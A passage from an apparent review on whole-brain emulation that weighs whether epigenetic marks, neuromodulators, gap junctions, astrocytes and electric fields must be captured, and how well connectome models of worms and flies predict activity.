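If marks in the nucleus keep a memory stable, the neurons active during learning should still differ from their neighbours long after training. *Epigenetic Changes and Chromatin Reorganization in Brain Function* describes a study in which Li-Huei Tsai and others isolated these neurons from the mouse hippocampus 90 minutes and five days after fear training, and during recall. Learning opened the chromatin at once, but few genes changed activity over the following days. At recall, parts of the DNA that learning had prepared came into contact with the genes they control, and many genes involved in making proteins near synapses became active.

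Tsai and Andrii Rudenko had already proposed an explanation in the collection by Poo and colleagues. They suggested that learning primes certain genes without turning them on. When the animal later recalls the memory, the primed genes respond by producing proteins that modify individual synapses. If so, the marks would affect how a memory changes after it is recalled.

Recent work extends this to the cortex. *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling* (2026) compared neurons that had taken part in a memory with neurons that had not, 7 and 28 days after learning. The two groups responded to recall with different patterns of gene activity, and the proposed cause is lasting changes in chromatin. Kupke, Loizou and colleagues (2025) report in *Hippocampal DNA methylation promotes contextual fear memory persistence by facilitating systems consolidation*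 that DNA methylation in the hippocampus helps a fear memory last by helping the cortex take it over. Brief marks in one region may therefore help start longer-lasting changes in another.

Other evidence suggests that a memory can last without the nucleus keeping the relevant genes more active. *Persistently Increased Expression of PKMzeta and Unbiased Gene Expression Profiles* (2026) examined the hippocampus a month after mice had learned to avoid a shock zone. PKMζ, an enzyme that may maintain strong synapses, was still elevated in the neurons involved in the memory. The persistence of the memory did not correlate with the activity of the PKMζ gene or of most other genes known to be crucial for memory, though it did correlate with the activity of *Arc*, *c-fos* and one similar gene in the dentate gyrus. The neurons could have accumulated the extra PKMζ by making more protein from the same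 amount of RNA or by breaking the protein down more slowly, and both can happen at the synapse.

### Gallistel's argument about numbers

The psychologist Charles Gallistel and others argue that neurons store content inside the cell. Animals remember quantities, such as how long after a tone a shock will come, or how far they have walked from their nest. To use these quantities, the brain has to retrieve them and combine them with others, as a computer does when it adds two numbers from its memory.

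Gallistel argues that a synapse's strength is a poor way to store a number because too many things affect it. Pairing a tone a few times with a shock that follows quickly might strengthen a synapse as much as pairing them many times with a longer delay. The brain could not then work out the delay from the synapse's strength. A molecule with many distinct states, such as DNA or RNA, could record the number exactly.

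One reply is that a network can store a number that no single synapse holds. Suppose a tone starts a changing pattern of activity, so that different neurons are active after a tenth of a second than after half a second. If the brain strengthens the outputs of whichever neurons are active when the shock arrives, the next tone will produce a response at the right moment. An emulation with the right synapses would reproduce that response, even if nobody could find the number in it.

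In 2014, Johansson and colleagues used Purkinje cells in ferrets to test whether neurons always need such a network. They stimulated the parallel fibres, which bring each Purkinje cell most of its input, and then stimulated its climbing fibre after a fixed delay. With training, the cell learned to pause its firing at a time that matched the delay. Because the researchers stimulated the parallel fibres directly and steadily, the input contained no changing pattern that could act as a clock. The timing also persisted when they blocked the nearby inhibitory neurons.

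This is the best evidence that a single neuron can store a quantity, but it doesn't show that the nucleus stores it. The pause comes within a few tenths of a second, much too fast for gene activity to produce it. The timer must consist of proteins already in place, possibly at the synapses. The nucleus might help set the timer by controlling which proteins the cell makes. An emulation of the cerebellum would then need to record the timer's setting in each Purkinje cell, but not the marks in the nucleus that produced it.

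### Memories that return, and memories in RNA

Some memories seem to survive the loss of the synaptic changes that accompanied them. In a 2014 experiment, Chen and colleagues trained *Aplysia* to react more strongly to touch, then reminded the animals of the training and blocked the processes that normally restabilise a memory after a reminder. The memory came back after brief retraining. In cultured neurons, similar treatments returned the number of synaptic contacts to its original level, but did not restore the original pattern, because the neurons had lost an apparently arbitrary mixture of old and new contacts.

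The cells must have kept some trace of the training, and the nucleus is a plausible place for it. But the trace might only have made it easier for the neurons to strengthen their synapses again. The reflex involves a general increase in sensitivity, so the cells would not have needed a record of which synapses they had lost.

Ryan, Tonegawa and others tested a more specific memory, that of a particular chamber. Light on the tagged cells brought the memory back even though a drug had removed most of the usual synaptic strengthening. Abraham and colleagues count this as support for storage within the cell, but note that the drug may have left changes at other synapses. The tagged cells had also kept their preferential connections, perhaps through formerly silent synapses that now worked weakly. In another part of the study, the researchers switched off CA1, a later stage of the hippocampal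 circuit, during training. Light on the tagged dentate gyrus cells then failed to bring back a memory. If the whole memory were held in the nuclei of those cells, switching off CA1 should not have prevented its storage.

In 2018, Bédécarrats and colleagues tried to transfer a memory from one animal to another. They gave *Aplysia* a series of tail shocks on two consecutive days, which made the animals withdraw more strongly from a light touch. They extracted RNA from these animals' nervous systems and injected it into untrained *Aplysia*. A day later, the recipients also reacted more strongly to touch, while animals that had received RNA from untrained donors did not. A drug that blocks DNA methylation prevented the effect, so the RNA seems to have worked by changing DNA methylation in the recipients' cells.

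Abraham and colleagues call this the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic view. David Glanzman, one of the review's three authors, led both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that memory-transfer experiments on flatworms and rats in the 1960s failed to replicate.

The main problem is that the RNA may have passed on only a general sensitivity. When the researchers applied RNA from trained animals to neurons in a dish, sensory neurons became more excitable and motor neurons did not. Some synapses between the two types grew stronger, but the average change was not statistically significant. An emulation could represent this effect with one setting for all the sensory neurons. A better test of whether RNA carries specific memories would be to train the donors to fear touch on one part of the body but not another, and see whether the recipients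 feared touch in the same place.

### How a nucleus could keep track of synapses

A nucleus that held a specific memory would have to record which of the neuron's thousands of synapses had changed, and send different instructions to each. Holliday imagined that a change in methylation would make a neuron fire when a familiar signal arrived. But if the change made the whole cell more responsive, the cell would respond to other signals too.

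Neurons can direct new proteins to particular synapses through synaptic tagging and capture. But in that process the nucleus supplies proteins to the whole cell, and tags at the synapses determine where they have an effect, so the information about which synapses to change is held at the synapses.

Abraham and colleagues speculate that the nuclei of connected neurons might identify one another by exchanging RNA. Neurons release RNA in small packets that other cells absorb, and Arc protein can form a virus-like shell that carries its own RNA between neurons. Nobody knows whether this RNA identifies the cell that sent it, or whether the receiving cell uses it in memory. Even if it did identify the sender, it would not distinguish between several synapses from the same cell.

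Lack of space is not the problem. The human genome has about 28 million of the usual methylation sites, and a neuron has two copies of the genome. If each site stores one bit, a neuron can hold

28 million × 2 = 56 million bits,

or 7 megabytes. For 86 billion neurons, the total is about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or 600 million gigabytes. A neuron with 10,000 synapses would have 5,600 bits available for each one.

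The usable capacity must be much smaller, because most of these marks help to keep the cell a neuron and can't change freely. But even if only 1% of the sites were available for memory, there would still be 56 bits per synapse, which is more than the 14 bits needed to identify one synapse out of 10,000. However, nobody has found a mechanism that could write such a list of synapses, read it, or keep it up to date as synapses appear and disappear.

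### What an emulation would need from the nucleus

If epigenetic changes are needed to form memories but do not store them, an emulation needs a rule for their effects but no record of the marks. Under this rule, strong activity would, after a delay, increase the supply of new proteins available to tagged synapses. Experiments on other brains could show how large the supply and how long the delay should be.

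If the marks keep memories stable, the emulation might also need a few slowly changing values for each neuron. The emulation's stored synaptic strengths would not decay without these values, but the work on *Arc* and on priming suggests that a neuron's chromatin state affects how easily the neuron reactivates and how its synapses change after recall. An emulation that left the values out could start with correct copies of a person's memories and later strengthen or weaken them incorrectly.

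Some of these values may be measurable in preserved tissue. Watt and colleagues used an antibody to estimate the amount of one kind of histone acetylation in individual nuclei in chemically fixed brain tissue. A total for each nucleus would not show which genes were open, but it might predict how readily the neuron would join or reactivate a memory. Researchers could test this by checking whether the total improved predictions based on excitability alone.

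If the marks hold the content of memories, an emulation would have to capture far more. A scanner would have to read millions of sites in every neuron, since averaging across cells would destroy the information. The builder would also need to know how neurons turn the pattern of marks into activity, because a list of marks would be useless without a rule for reading it.

Even then, copying the synapses and channels might capture most of what a person could remember at the time of the scan, because recall is too fast to depend on reading DNA. The emulation would lose dormant memories, which the nucleus had kept after the synapses lost them. To look for such memories, researchers could train an animal to fear one sound and not another, confirm under a microscope that the relevant connections had gone, and then give it a reminder that favoured neither sound. If the animal again feared only the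 original sound, its cells would have kept information specific to that sound without those connections. Until such an experiment succeeds, a builder has little reason to record the full pattern of marks.

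## The view that signals outside chemical synapses must be included

A perfect copy of every neuron, from its synapses to its nucleus, would still leave out some of the ways cells affect one another. Neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they share no synapse with. Some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours through pores. Astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, respond to nearby neurons and signal back to them, and the electric field around active tissue slightly changes the voltage of the cells in it. Because a map of chemical synapses shows none of these interactions, an emulation built from one would, on this view, miss some signals entirely and treat the rest as if the brain were always in the same state.

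Few modellers have tested this view by adding the missing signals to their models. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, and that the importance of gap junctions and glia remains poorly understood. How much detail a signal needs depends mostly on its speed and range. A single concentration value can represent a slow chemical that reaches thousands of cells, but a fast current between two particular neurons needs its own entry in the wiring map.

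### How neuromodulators act on a neuron

At a fast synapse, the neurotransmitter opens an ion channel directly, and the effect is usually over within hundredths of a second. Most neuromodulators instead bind to a receptor that activates a G protein inside the cell. The G protein turns an enzyme up or down, which changes the amount of a small molecule such as cyclic AMP. This "second messenger" spreads through part of the cell and activates other enzymes, which attach phosphates to ion channels and synaptic proteins. The effects can last for seconds, minutes or hours. Dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and neuropeptides work mainly this way. Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that neurons release from packets called dense-core vesicles, often away from any synapse.

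The released molecules travel through the fluid between cells, which fills about a fifth of the brain in gaps roughly 20 nanometres wide. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single synapse had a half-life of 100 milliseconds and could be detected by other cells up to 20 micrometres away. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, can reach 100 to 200 micrometres. Diffusing ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long.

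Researchers have not found all the neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 in 2008, and cited an estimate that matching the remaining "orphan" receptors to the molecules that activate them would reveal about 50 more. They think an emulation probably has to model all modulatory interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

A model can leave out most of the chemistry between the receptor and the channel. If *ḡ* is a channel's normal maximum conductance, its conductance under a neuromodulator could be

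*ḡ′ = ḡ [1 + (s − 1) m]*

where *m* runs from 0 (no neuromodulator) to 1 (full effect), and *s* is the factor by which the full effect multiplies the conductance. If dopamine at full effect cuts a potassium conductance to 60% of normal, a half-strength dose (*m* = 0.5) cuts it to 80%. *Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda* (2021) takes this general approach to the striatum, a deep brain region involved in choosing actions. It adds modulation parameters to each cell type's channels and receptors, then adjusts them until the model cells respond to dopamine as real ones do. Modellers can fit such factors once per cell type, as long as experience has not changed the number of receptors on individual cells.

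### One circuit with several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion of the crab, a cluster of about 30 neurons, shows how much neuromodulators can change a circuit's activity without changing its wiring. Its pyloric circuit filters food in a cycle of about one second, and its gastric mill circuit chews food in a cycle of about ten seconds. Neurons elsewhere supply the ganglion with neuromodulators. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, cut off this supply. Within 30 minutes, the pyloric rhythm slowed and the relative timing of its neurons changed, and these changes persisted.

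A neuromodulator can make a neuron from one circuit take part in a second circuit as well. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024) bathed the ganglion in the neuropeptide Gly¹-SIFamide. They also silenced the LP neuron, because the cell that naturally releases this peptide also inhibits LP. The LPG neuron, which normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, began to fire long bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm too. The pyloric rhythm sped up during these bursts and slowed when another gastric mill neuron was active. Both effects disappeared after the researchers killed the LPG neurons with a dye and bright light, so the peptide had turned LPG into a link between the circuits.

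Neuromodulators act on many parts of the circuit at once. *Dopamine*, a 2014 review, reports that dopamine alters at least four ion currents in the pyloric circuit, as well as the strength of its synapses and the part of the axon where spikes begin. An emulation of the ganglion would therefore have to track each neuromodulator. This takes fairly little computation here, because a single concentration for each could serve the whole ganglion. It is harder to measure how every type of cell responds to each neuromodulator, alone and in combination.

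### A map of the worm's neuropeptides

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all its synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped its neuropeptide signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They started with laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors and kept 92 pairings that worked at low concentrations. They then used gene activity data to find which neurons make each peptide and each receptor. They counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes its receptor, and fibres from both run through the same bundle.

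By this rule, 34% of all possible peptide connections between neurons exist, or 44% if peptides can also travel between bundles in the same part of the body. For chemical synapses, the figure is only 2.5%. Only about 5% of the neuron pairs with a peptide connection also have a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet the worm dies without them. In the peptide map, they have strong connections to and from the rest of the nervous system.

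These are possible connections, because a neuron that makes a peptide may not release enough of it, or may not release it at the right time, to affect a particular neighbour. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used strict cut-offs for gene activity, so the map could also be missing real connections.

Although 34 per cent of the possible pairs are connected, which makes about 31,000 connections, a model would not need to store each one. It could store which peptides each neuron releases, which receptors it has and where its branches run, and derive the connections from these. In a larger brain, cell types could supply much of the information about peptides and receptors, and a structural scan could show where the branches run.

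### Measured signals against the wiring

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals travel in living worms. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time for up to half a second, and tracked calcium in the head's other neurons for 30 seconds, since calcium rises when a neuron is active. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many pairs reliably showed no response even though a synapse joins them.

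The researchers then simulated the same experiment using the wiring map. They estimated each connection's strength from its synapses and used gene activity to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But over all pairs, the predictions had an *R²* below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. When the researchers instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections, the match improved but was still poor.

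To test whether chemicals outside the synapses explained the gap, Randi and colleagues studied 18 mutant worms that cannot release dense-core vesicles properly. The wiring predicted signals in these worms somewhat better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal that was reliable in normal worms was reliably absent in the mutants, which makes those pairs candidates for communication entirely outside synapses. In normal worms, signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some took less than a second.

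Experiments on the neuron RID support this view without relying on a model. RID has few, weak synapses, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that have receptors for its peptides. The shortest synaptic routes from RID to these neurons depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four worms' wiring maps. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent.

This is good evidence that neuropeptides can act as quick signals as well as slow adjustments. It is much weaker evidence that they explain most of the wiring map's failure, because most of it remained in the mutants. The simulation may have misrepresented the synapses, the timing of responses, or how neurons combine their inputs. The experimental worms also had added genes that made them sluggish, and the researchers immobilised them for the recordings.

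Peptides may act more slowly in people than in the worm. Randi and colleagues point out that signalling by diffusion may be particularly well suited to such a small animal. Mammals have neuropeptides and their receptors throughout the cortex, but the longer distances could make the signals slower, weaker or more local.

### Gap junctions

A gap junction is a cluster of channels that joins the insides of two cells. Current flows through it with almost no delay, following the same rule as current between neighbouring pieces of one neuron in a compartment model. In mammals, gap junctions are especially common between inhibitory neurons, where they help cells fire together. They are easy to simulate, so the main problem is finding them.

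Under an electron microscope, a gap junction appears as two membranes running side by side about 2 nanometres apart, but this pattern is clear only if the slice cuts across the membranes at a good angle. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (2018) reports that some junctions remain ambiguous even in thin, well-stained slices. Tilting a slice and imaging it from several angles helps, but the paper describes this as unrealistic for an entire worm's nervous system, let alone a human one. Uncertain junctions were instead checked against the same neurons in other worms. This check would not work for a person, because human neurons do not have exact counterparts in other people's brains.

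Preparing the tissue makes the problem worse. The usual chemical fixatives cause ions and then water to enter the cells, which swell until unconnected membranes touch. Pallotto, Watkins and colleagues (2015), in *Extracellular space preservation aids the connectomic analysis of neural circuits*, prevented most of this swelling in slices of mouse brain with a more concentrated solution. Gap junctions in a known circuit of the retina then became easy to identify, because other membranes no longer pressed together.

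Another way to find gap junctions is to label their proteins. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) used antibodies in expanded tissue to show gap junctions, inhibitory synapses and excitatory synapses in the same sample. The gap junction antibody was for connexin-43, which forms junctions between astrocytes. Junctions between neurons mostly use connexin-36, so someone building an emulation would need to label that too.

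An experiment on worms shows how missing a gap junction could make an emulation behave wrongly. When food is scarce, young *C. elegans* can enter a hardy stage called dauer. Dauers back away from a harmful chemical for about one body bend, whereas adults continue for about two. In *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, Choe, Hall and colleagues (2026) found extra gap junctions in the dauer's escape circuit. They gave adults an artificial version of one of these junctions, between the neuron types AVB and AVD. The adults' neurons then responded more quickly, and their retreats became about as short as a dauer's.

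Adding a different dauer junction also shortened the retreat, but strengthening a junction that adults already have did not. Dauers start to retreat about as readily as adults, despite their extra junctions. Some junctions therefore matter much more than others, and it is not obvious from a wiring map which ones do. The artificial junctions used a mammalian protein, so they may have been stronger or weaker than the natural ones. Even so, an emulation should record gap junctions individually, as it does synapses, and estimate their conductance.

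### Astrocytes and memory

Astrocytes do not fire spikes, but their internal calcium rises in response to neurotransmitters and neuromodulators. These rises typically take seconds and can spread through an astrocyte or to its neighbours. Astrocytes also clear neurotransmitter and potassium from the surrounding fluid, and can release chemicals that excite or inhibit neurons. A single human astrocyte may touch more than a million synapses.

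In 2024, Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues used the *c-fos* method to tag astrocytes instead of neurons in the mouse hippocampus during fear training. When they later activated the tagged astrocytes in a harmless place, the mice froze. Removing the gene *NFIA* from these astrocytes impaired recall. The experiment shows that particular astrocytes can trigger recall and contribute to it, but not that they store the memory, because they lay close to the neurons that had been active in training and could have stimulated them.

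Jun Nagai's group reported in 2025 that astrocytes may also keep a slow record of an emotional experience. Over the day or so after mice had a frightening experience, some of their astrocytes made more noradrenaline receptors. These astrocytes then responded more strongly when the mice recalled the event, and interfering with the astrocytes made the memory less stable. An emulation might have to copy receptor numbers that change over days, though they seem more likely to mark a memory as important than to specify what happened.

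Other experiments from 2025 suggest that noradrenaline affects neurons partly through astrocytes. Thomas Papouin's group found that noradrenaline weakened synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus even without acting on the neurons' receptors. Deleting the receptors from astrocytes eliminated the effect. The astrocytes released ATP, which enzymes converted to adenosine, and the adenosine reduced the release of neurotransmitter. Misha Ahrens's group found a similar chain in larval zebrafish, which stop swimming for a while when swimming fails to move them forward. An emulation could represent this chain as a delayed effect of noradrenaline on synapses, without simulating each astrocyte, unless differences between astrocytes turned out to matter.

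Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov made a much stronger proposal in 2025, based on a mathematical model. In their network, a small branch of an astrocyte wraps each synapse, and calcium carries signals between the branches. The strengths of these calcium links store the memories. A network of *N* neurons has up to *N²* synapses, and therefore up to *N⁴* links between branches. The number of memories can then grow in proportion to *N³*, whereas in the classic Hopfield network, which stores memories only in synapses, it grows in proportion to *N*.

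The model shows that such a network could store a great deal, but nobody has found calcium links within an astrocyte whose strengths learning can adjust separately. The number of links is also hard to believe. An astrocyte with a million branches has 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of branches, so if every pair were linked, a few thousand astrocytes would have more adjustable links than the brain has synapses. A real cell would presumably use far fewer, which would reduce the advantage. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest interfering with the spread of calcium inside astrocytes to see whether memory suffers. A better test for emulation would be to disturb the links after learning and then restore calcium signalling, since a memory stored in those links should not return.

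### Electric fields

Current flowing in and out of neurons creates an electric field in the fluid around them. That field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of other neurons, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Natural fields in the cortex are usually no more than a few millivolts per millimetre.

In 2011, Costas Anastassiou, Rodrigo Perin, Henry Markram and Christof Koch measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron typically needs a rise of 10 to 20 millivolts to fire. But a neuron already close to its threshold needs only a small rise, and the fields could strongly influence when such neurons fired, especially if the fields changed at fewer than eight cycles per second. Because the same field affects many neurons at once, they may also fire closer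 together in time.

Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller propose that electric fields hold the content of working memory and guide neurons into the right pattern of activity. Using recordings from monkeys that were remembering the location of a target, they calculated the field that the neurons would have produced. The field was more consistent from trial to trial than the neurons' activity, and statistical tests suggested that the field influenced the neurons. With Gene Fridman, they have also suggested that fields act on the cytoskeleton.

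The evidence for these larger claims is indirect. A field combines the activity of many neurons, so, like an average, it should be steadier than any one of them. A statistical test can show that the field helps predict the neurons' later activity, but not that it causes that activity, because both could depend on unrecorded neurons. To show causation, researchers would need to cancel the natural field in a working brain and see whether the animal forgot the target.

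Sandberg and Bostrom expect ephaptic effects to be local, because the fluid between cells and the insulation around axons weaken them in most of the brain. They name the olfactory system as a possible exception. An emulation that reproduced the neurons could calculate the electric field from their currents, so a scan would not have to record it.

### Myelin and the extracellular matrix

Other glial cells wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. Learning can change myelin. In 2014, William Richardson's group prevented adult mice from making new myelin-forming cells, and the mice had trouble learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. An emulation can represent myelin with one delay for each section of axon. Raising the speed along a 10-centimetre axon from 5 to 10 metres per second, for example, cuts the delay from 20 milliseconds to 10. An electron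 microscope already shows the thickness of myelin, so including it adds little to the work of scanning.

The extracellular matrix is a mesh of proteins and sugars between cells. Around some neurons it forms dense perineuronal nets, with holes where synapses attach. Roger Tsien suggested in 2013 that the pattern of holes could store very old memories, because the nets' proteins last much longer than those in synapses. In a 2009 experiment, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult mice. If they did this before fear training, later training could erase the fear permanently, which normally happens only in young animals. Dissolving the nets after fear training did not have this effect. The nets therefore seem to protect new memories, but the result does not suggest that the holes store them. If the holes matter, the connectome may already contain most of the information,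 since the holes are where the synapses are.

### Coarse grids and slow updates

A computer can model a chemical or a field between cells by dividing the brain into small cubes and storing a few values for each. Making the cubes ten times wider reduces their number a thousandfold. For electric fields, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest cubes 10 micrometres wide, or about 1.4 trillion for the whole brain. Storing the field and the tissue's conductivity would take roughly 10 terabytes, which they consider manageable. Updating the cubes would take about as much processing as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell. But if slow fields matter most, as in the rat slices, the computer could update them much less often than it updates the neurons.

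A model could use larger cubes to track chemicals that spread widely. Cubes 100 micrometres wide would divide the brain into only 1.4 billion pieces, so tracking 200 neuromodulators would take 280 billion values. That grid would be too coarse for dopamine near the synapse that released it, so the model might need smaller cubes or a separate rule there. Hormones and other signals from the body mostly change over seconds or longer, so a simplified model of the body could supply them.

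If astrocytes process information in fine detail, Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to increase the storage an emulation needs by at least a factor of ten. They expect a much smaller increase in processing, because calcium in astrocytes changes slowly. If astrocytes added ten times as many values, each updated a thousand times less often, they would add only about 1% to the number of updates.

A scan would also have to show the shape of the spaces through which chemicals and currents travel. Ordinary fixation shrinks these spaces from 15–25% of the tissue to less than 5%, so a high-resolution scan may not capture them as easily as Sandberg and Bostrom expect. Pallotto and colleagues were able to keep the spaces open, but their aim was to make cells easier to trace, not to reproduce the natural spacing. In a model built with the shrunken spaces, chemicals would spread too slowly and electric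 fields would be too strong, so it would need corrections based on measurements from living brains.

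## Whether a wiring map can predict brain activity

If a map of synapses, with a few values fitted for each type of cell, predicted what a brain does, then ion channels, pumps, synaptic proteins and neuropeptides would matter less to an emulation. A builder could fit the finer detail or ignore it. The roundworm's wiring map predicted measured signals poorly. Models of the fruit fly, whose brain has several hundred times as many neurons, have done much better, though on easier tests.

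### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the central brain of an adult fly. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron, and all have the same properties. The voltage *v* and the incoming signal *g* follow

*dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g / τ*

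where *V₀* is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The incoming signal fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*), and the voltage drifts back to rest over about 20 (*T*). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Its spike changes *g* in each receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, upwards if the firing neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory.

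The 0.275 value is the only free parameter. The number of synapses comes from the wiring map, their signs from predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter, and the other values from earlier work on flies. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked the response of MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 run out of 100.

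Shiu and colleagues also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 of these types would trigger MN9. Of those, 10 made flies extend the proboscis, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%, but most types have no effect on the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

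Some correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low salt. The model predicted that they would instead suppress the response to sugar, though they could not abolish it if the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both points. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons from the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, whereas someone looking only at the direct connections would probably have expected both to do so.

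Two of the model's errors probably arose because it omits spontaneous firing and neuropeptides. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, possibly because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. The model failed to predict this. Its neurons never fire without input, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides only in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent.

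These tests mostly checked whether a neuron would respond or a fly would move. Shiu and colleagues warn that the predicted firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The wiring came from one fly and the experiments from others. The results therefore support a model of a typical fly's reflexes, but they don't show whether wiring captures what an individual fly has learned.

### Training the missing values on a task

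Giving every neuron the same properties is a drastic simplification. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let properties differ between cell types. They modelled the motion-sensing pathways behind one eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because they took the wiring from the connectome, they had only 734 values to find: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each connected pair of types.

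The researchers found these values with deep learning, adjusting them until the network could estimate motion in film clips. They used no recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the results with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Experimenters already knew whether cells of 32 types respond more to light getting brighter or darker, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted which cells first detect the direction of motion.

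When the models kept the real wiring but had random values for the cells and synapses, they still predicted responses to brightness, but not to direction. When the wiring was known only between cell types, and not between individual cells, they predicted poorly even after training. Merging all excitatory cell types into one and all inhibitory types into another was about as bad as using random values. An emulation of this circuit would therefore need both detailed wiring and separate values for different cell types.

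Even with both, the trained models did not all work the same way. In some, a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so a model could detect motion almost as well by the wrong mechanism. In the downward models, two of T4c's input types had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring T4c's preferred direction was enough to rule out those models and predict its inputs' preferences correctly.

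Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works partly because most pairs of neurons in a brain are not connected. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating one network as the "brain" and training a second with the same connections but unknown strengths. The median correlation between matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density. This is a good reason to measure synapse size, although the artificial networks had no loops and were much simpler than a brain.

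The fly's visual system is also an unusually favourable case. It consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, many of its neurons are small enough to model as a single compartment, and researchers know one of its main tasks. Nobody could write down an equivalent task for most of the human cortex. Training on a task pushes a model towards doing it well, whereas an emulation of a person should also reproduce the person's weaknesses.

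### A virtual fly with a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team, which includes Philip Shiu, joined the whole-brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, and turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands that move the body. For example, virtual dust on the antennae activates touch neurons, which activate the neurons that trigger grooming.

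Much of what looks lifelike in the virtual fly comes from outside the brain model. The brain model only sends commands, such as which way to turn and how fast to walk, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these into leg movements. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body. The virtual fly uses a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The program also feeds in activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon Systems calls this activity "decorative" because it hardly changes what the virtual fly does.

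According to Eon Systems, the virtual fly's neurons lack dendritic computation and a variety of ion channels. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely absent, so the fly can't respond to sugar differently after a meal. The company says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour, and expects that more learning and more data on neural activity will be necessary.

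The demonstration shows that a wiring-based brain can run in a loop with a body. To find out how much the wiring contributes, researchers could connect the same body to a brain with shuffled wiring. But they would have to choose the links to the body again for the shuffled brain, since the existing links suit the original wiring.

### Fair comparisons between wirings

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines this problem. A wiring map does not specify how excitable each cell type is or how quickly synapses change. Modellers often adjust these values until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the shuffled wiring, which puts the shuffled wiring at a disadvantage. Liu compared three procedures on two fly circuits: the mushroom body, where flies learn which odours predict reward or punishment, and a ring of neurons that tracks the direction the fly is facing. The table gives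 the real wiring's score minus the altered wiring's score.

| Change to the wiring | Values tuned for the real wiring only | Values tuned separately for each wiring | Separate tuning, within limits set by other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom body: outputs of odour cells swapped between subtypes | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Mushroom body: reward and punishment signals mixed | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
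| Direction circuit: all connections rewired | +0.72 | About +0.61 | No suitable data |

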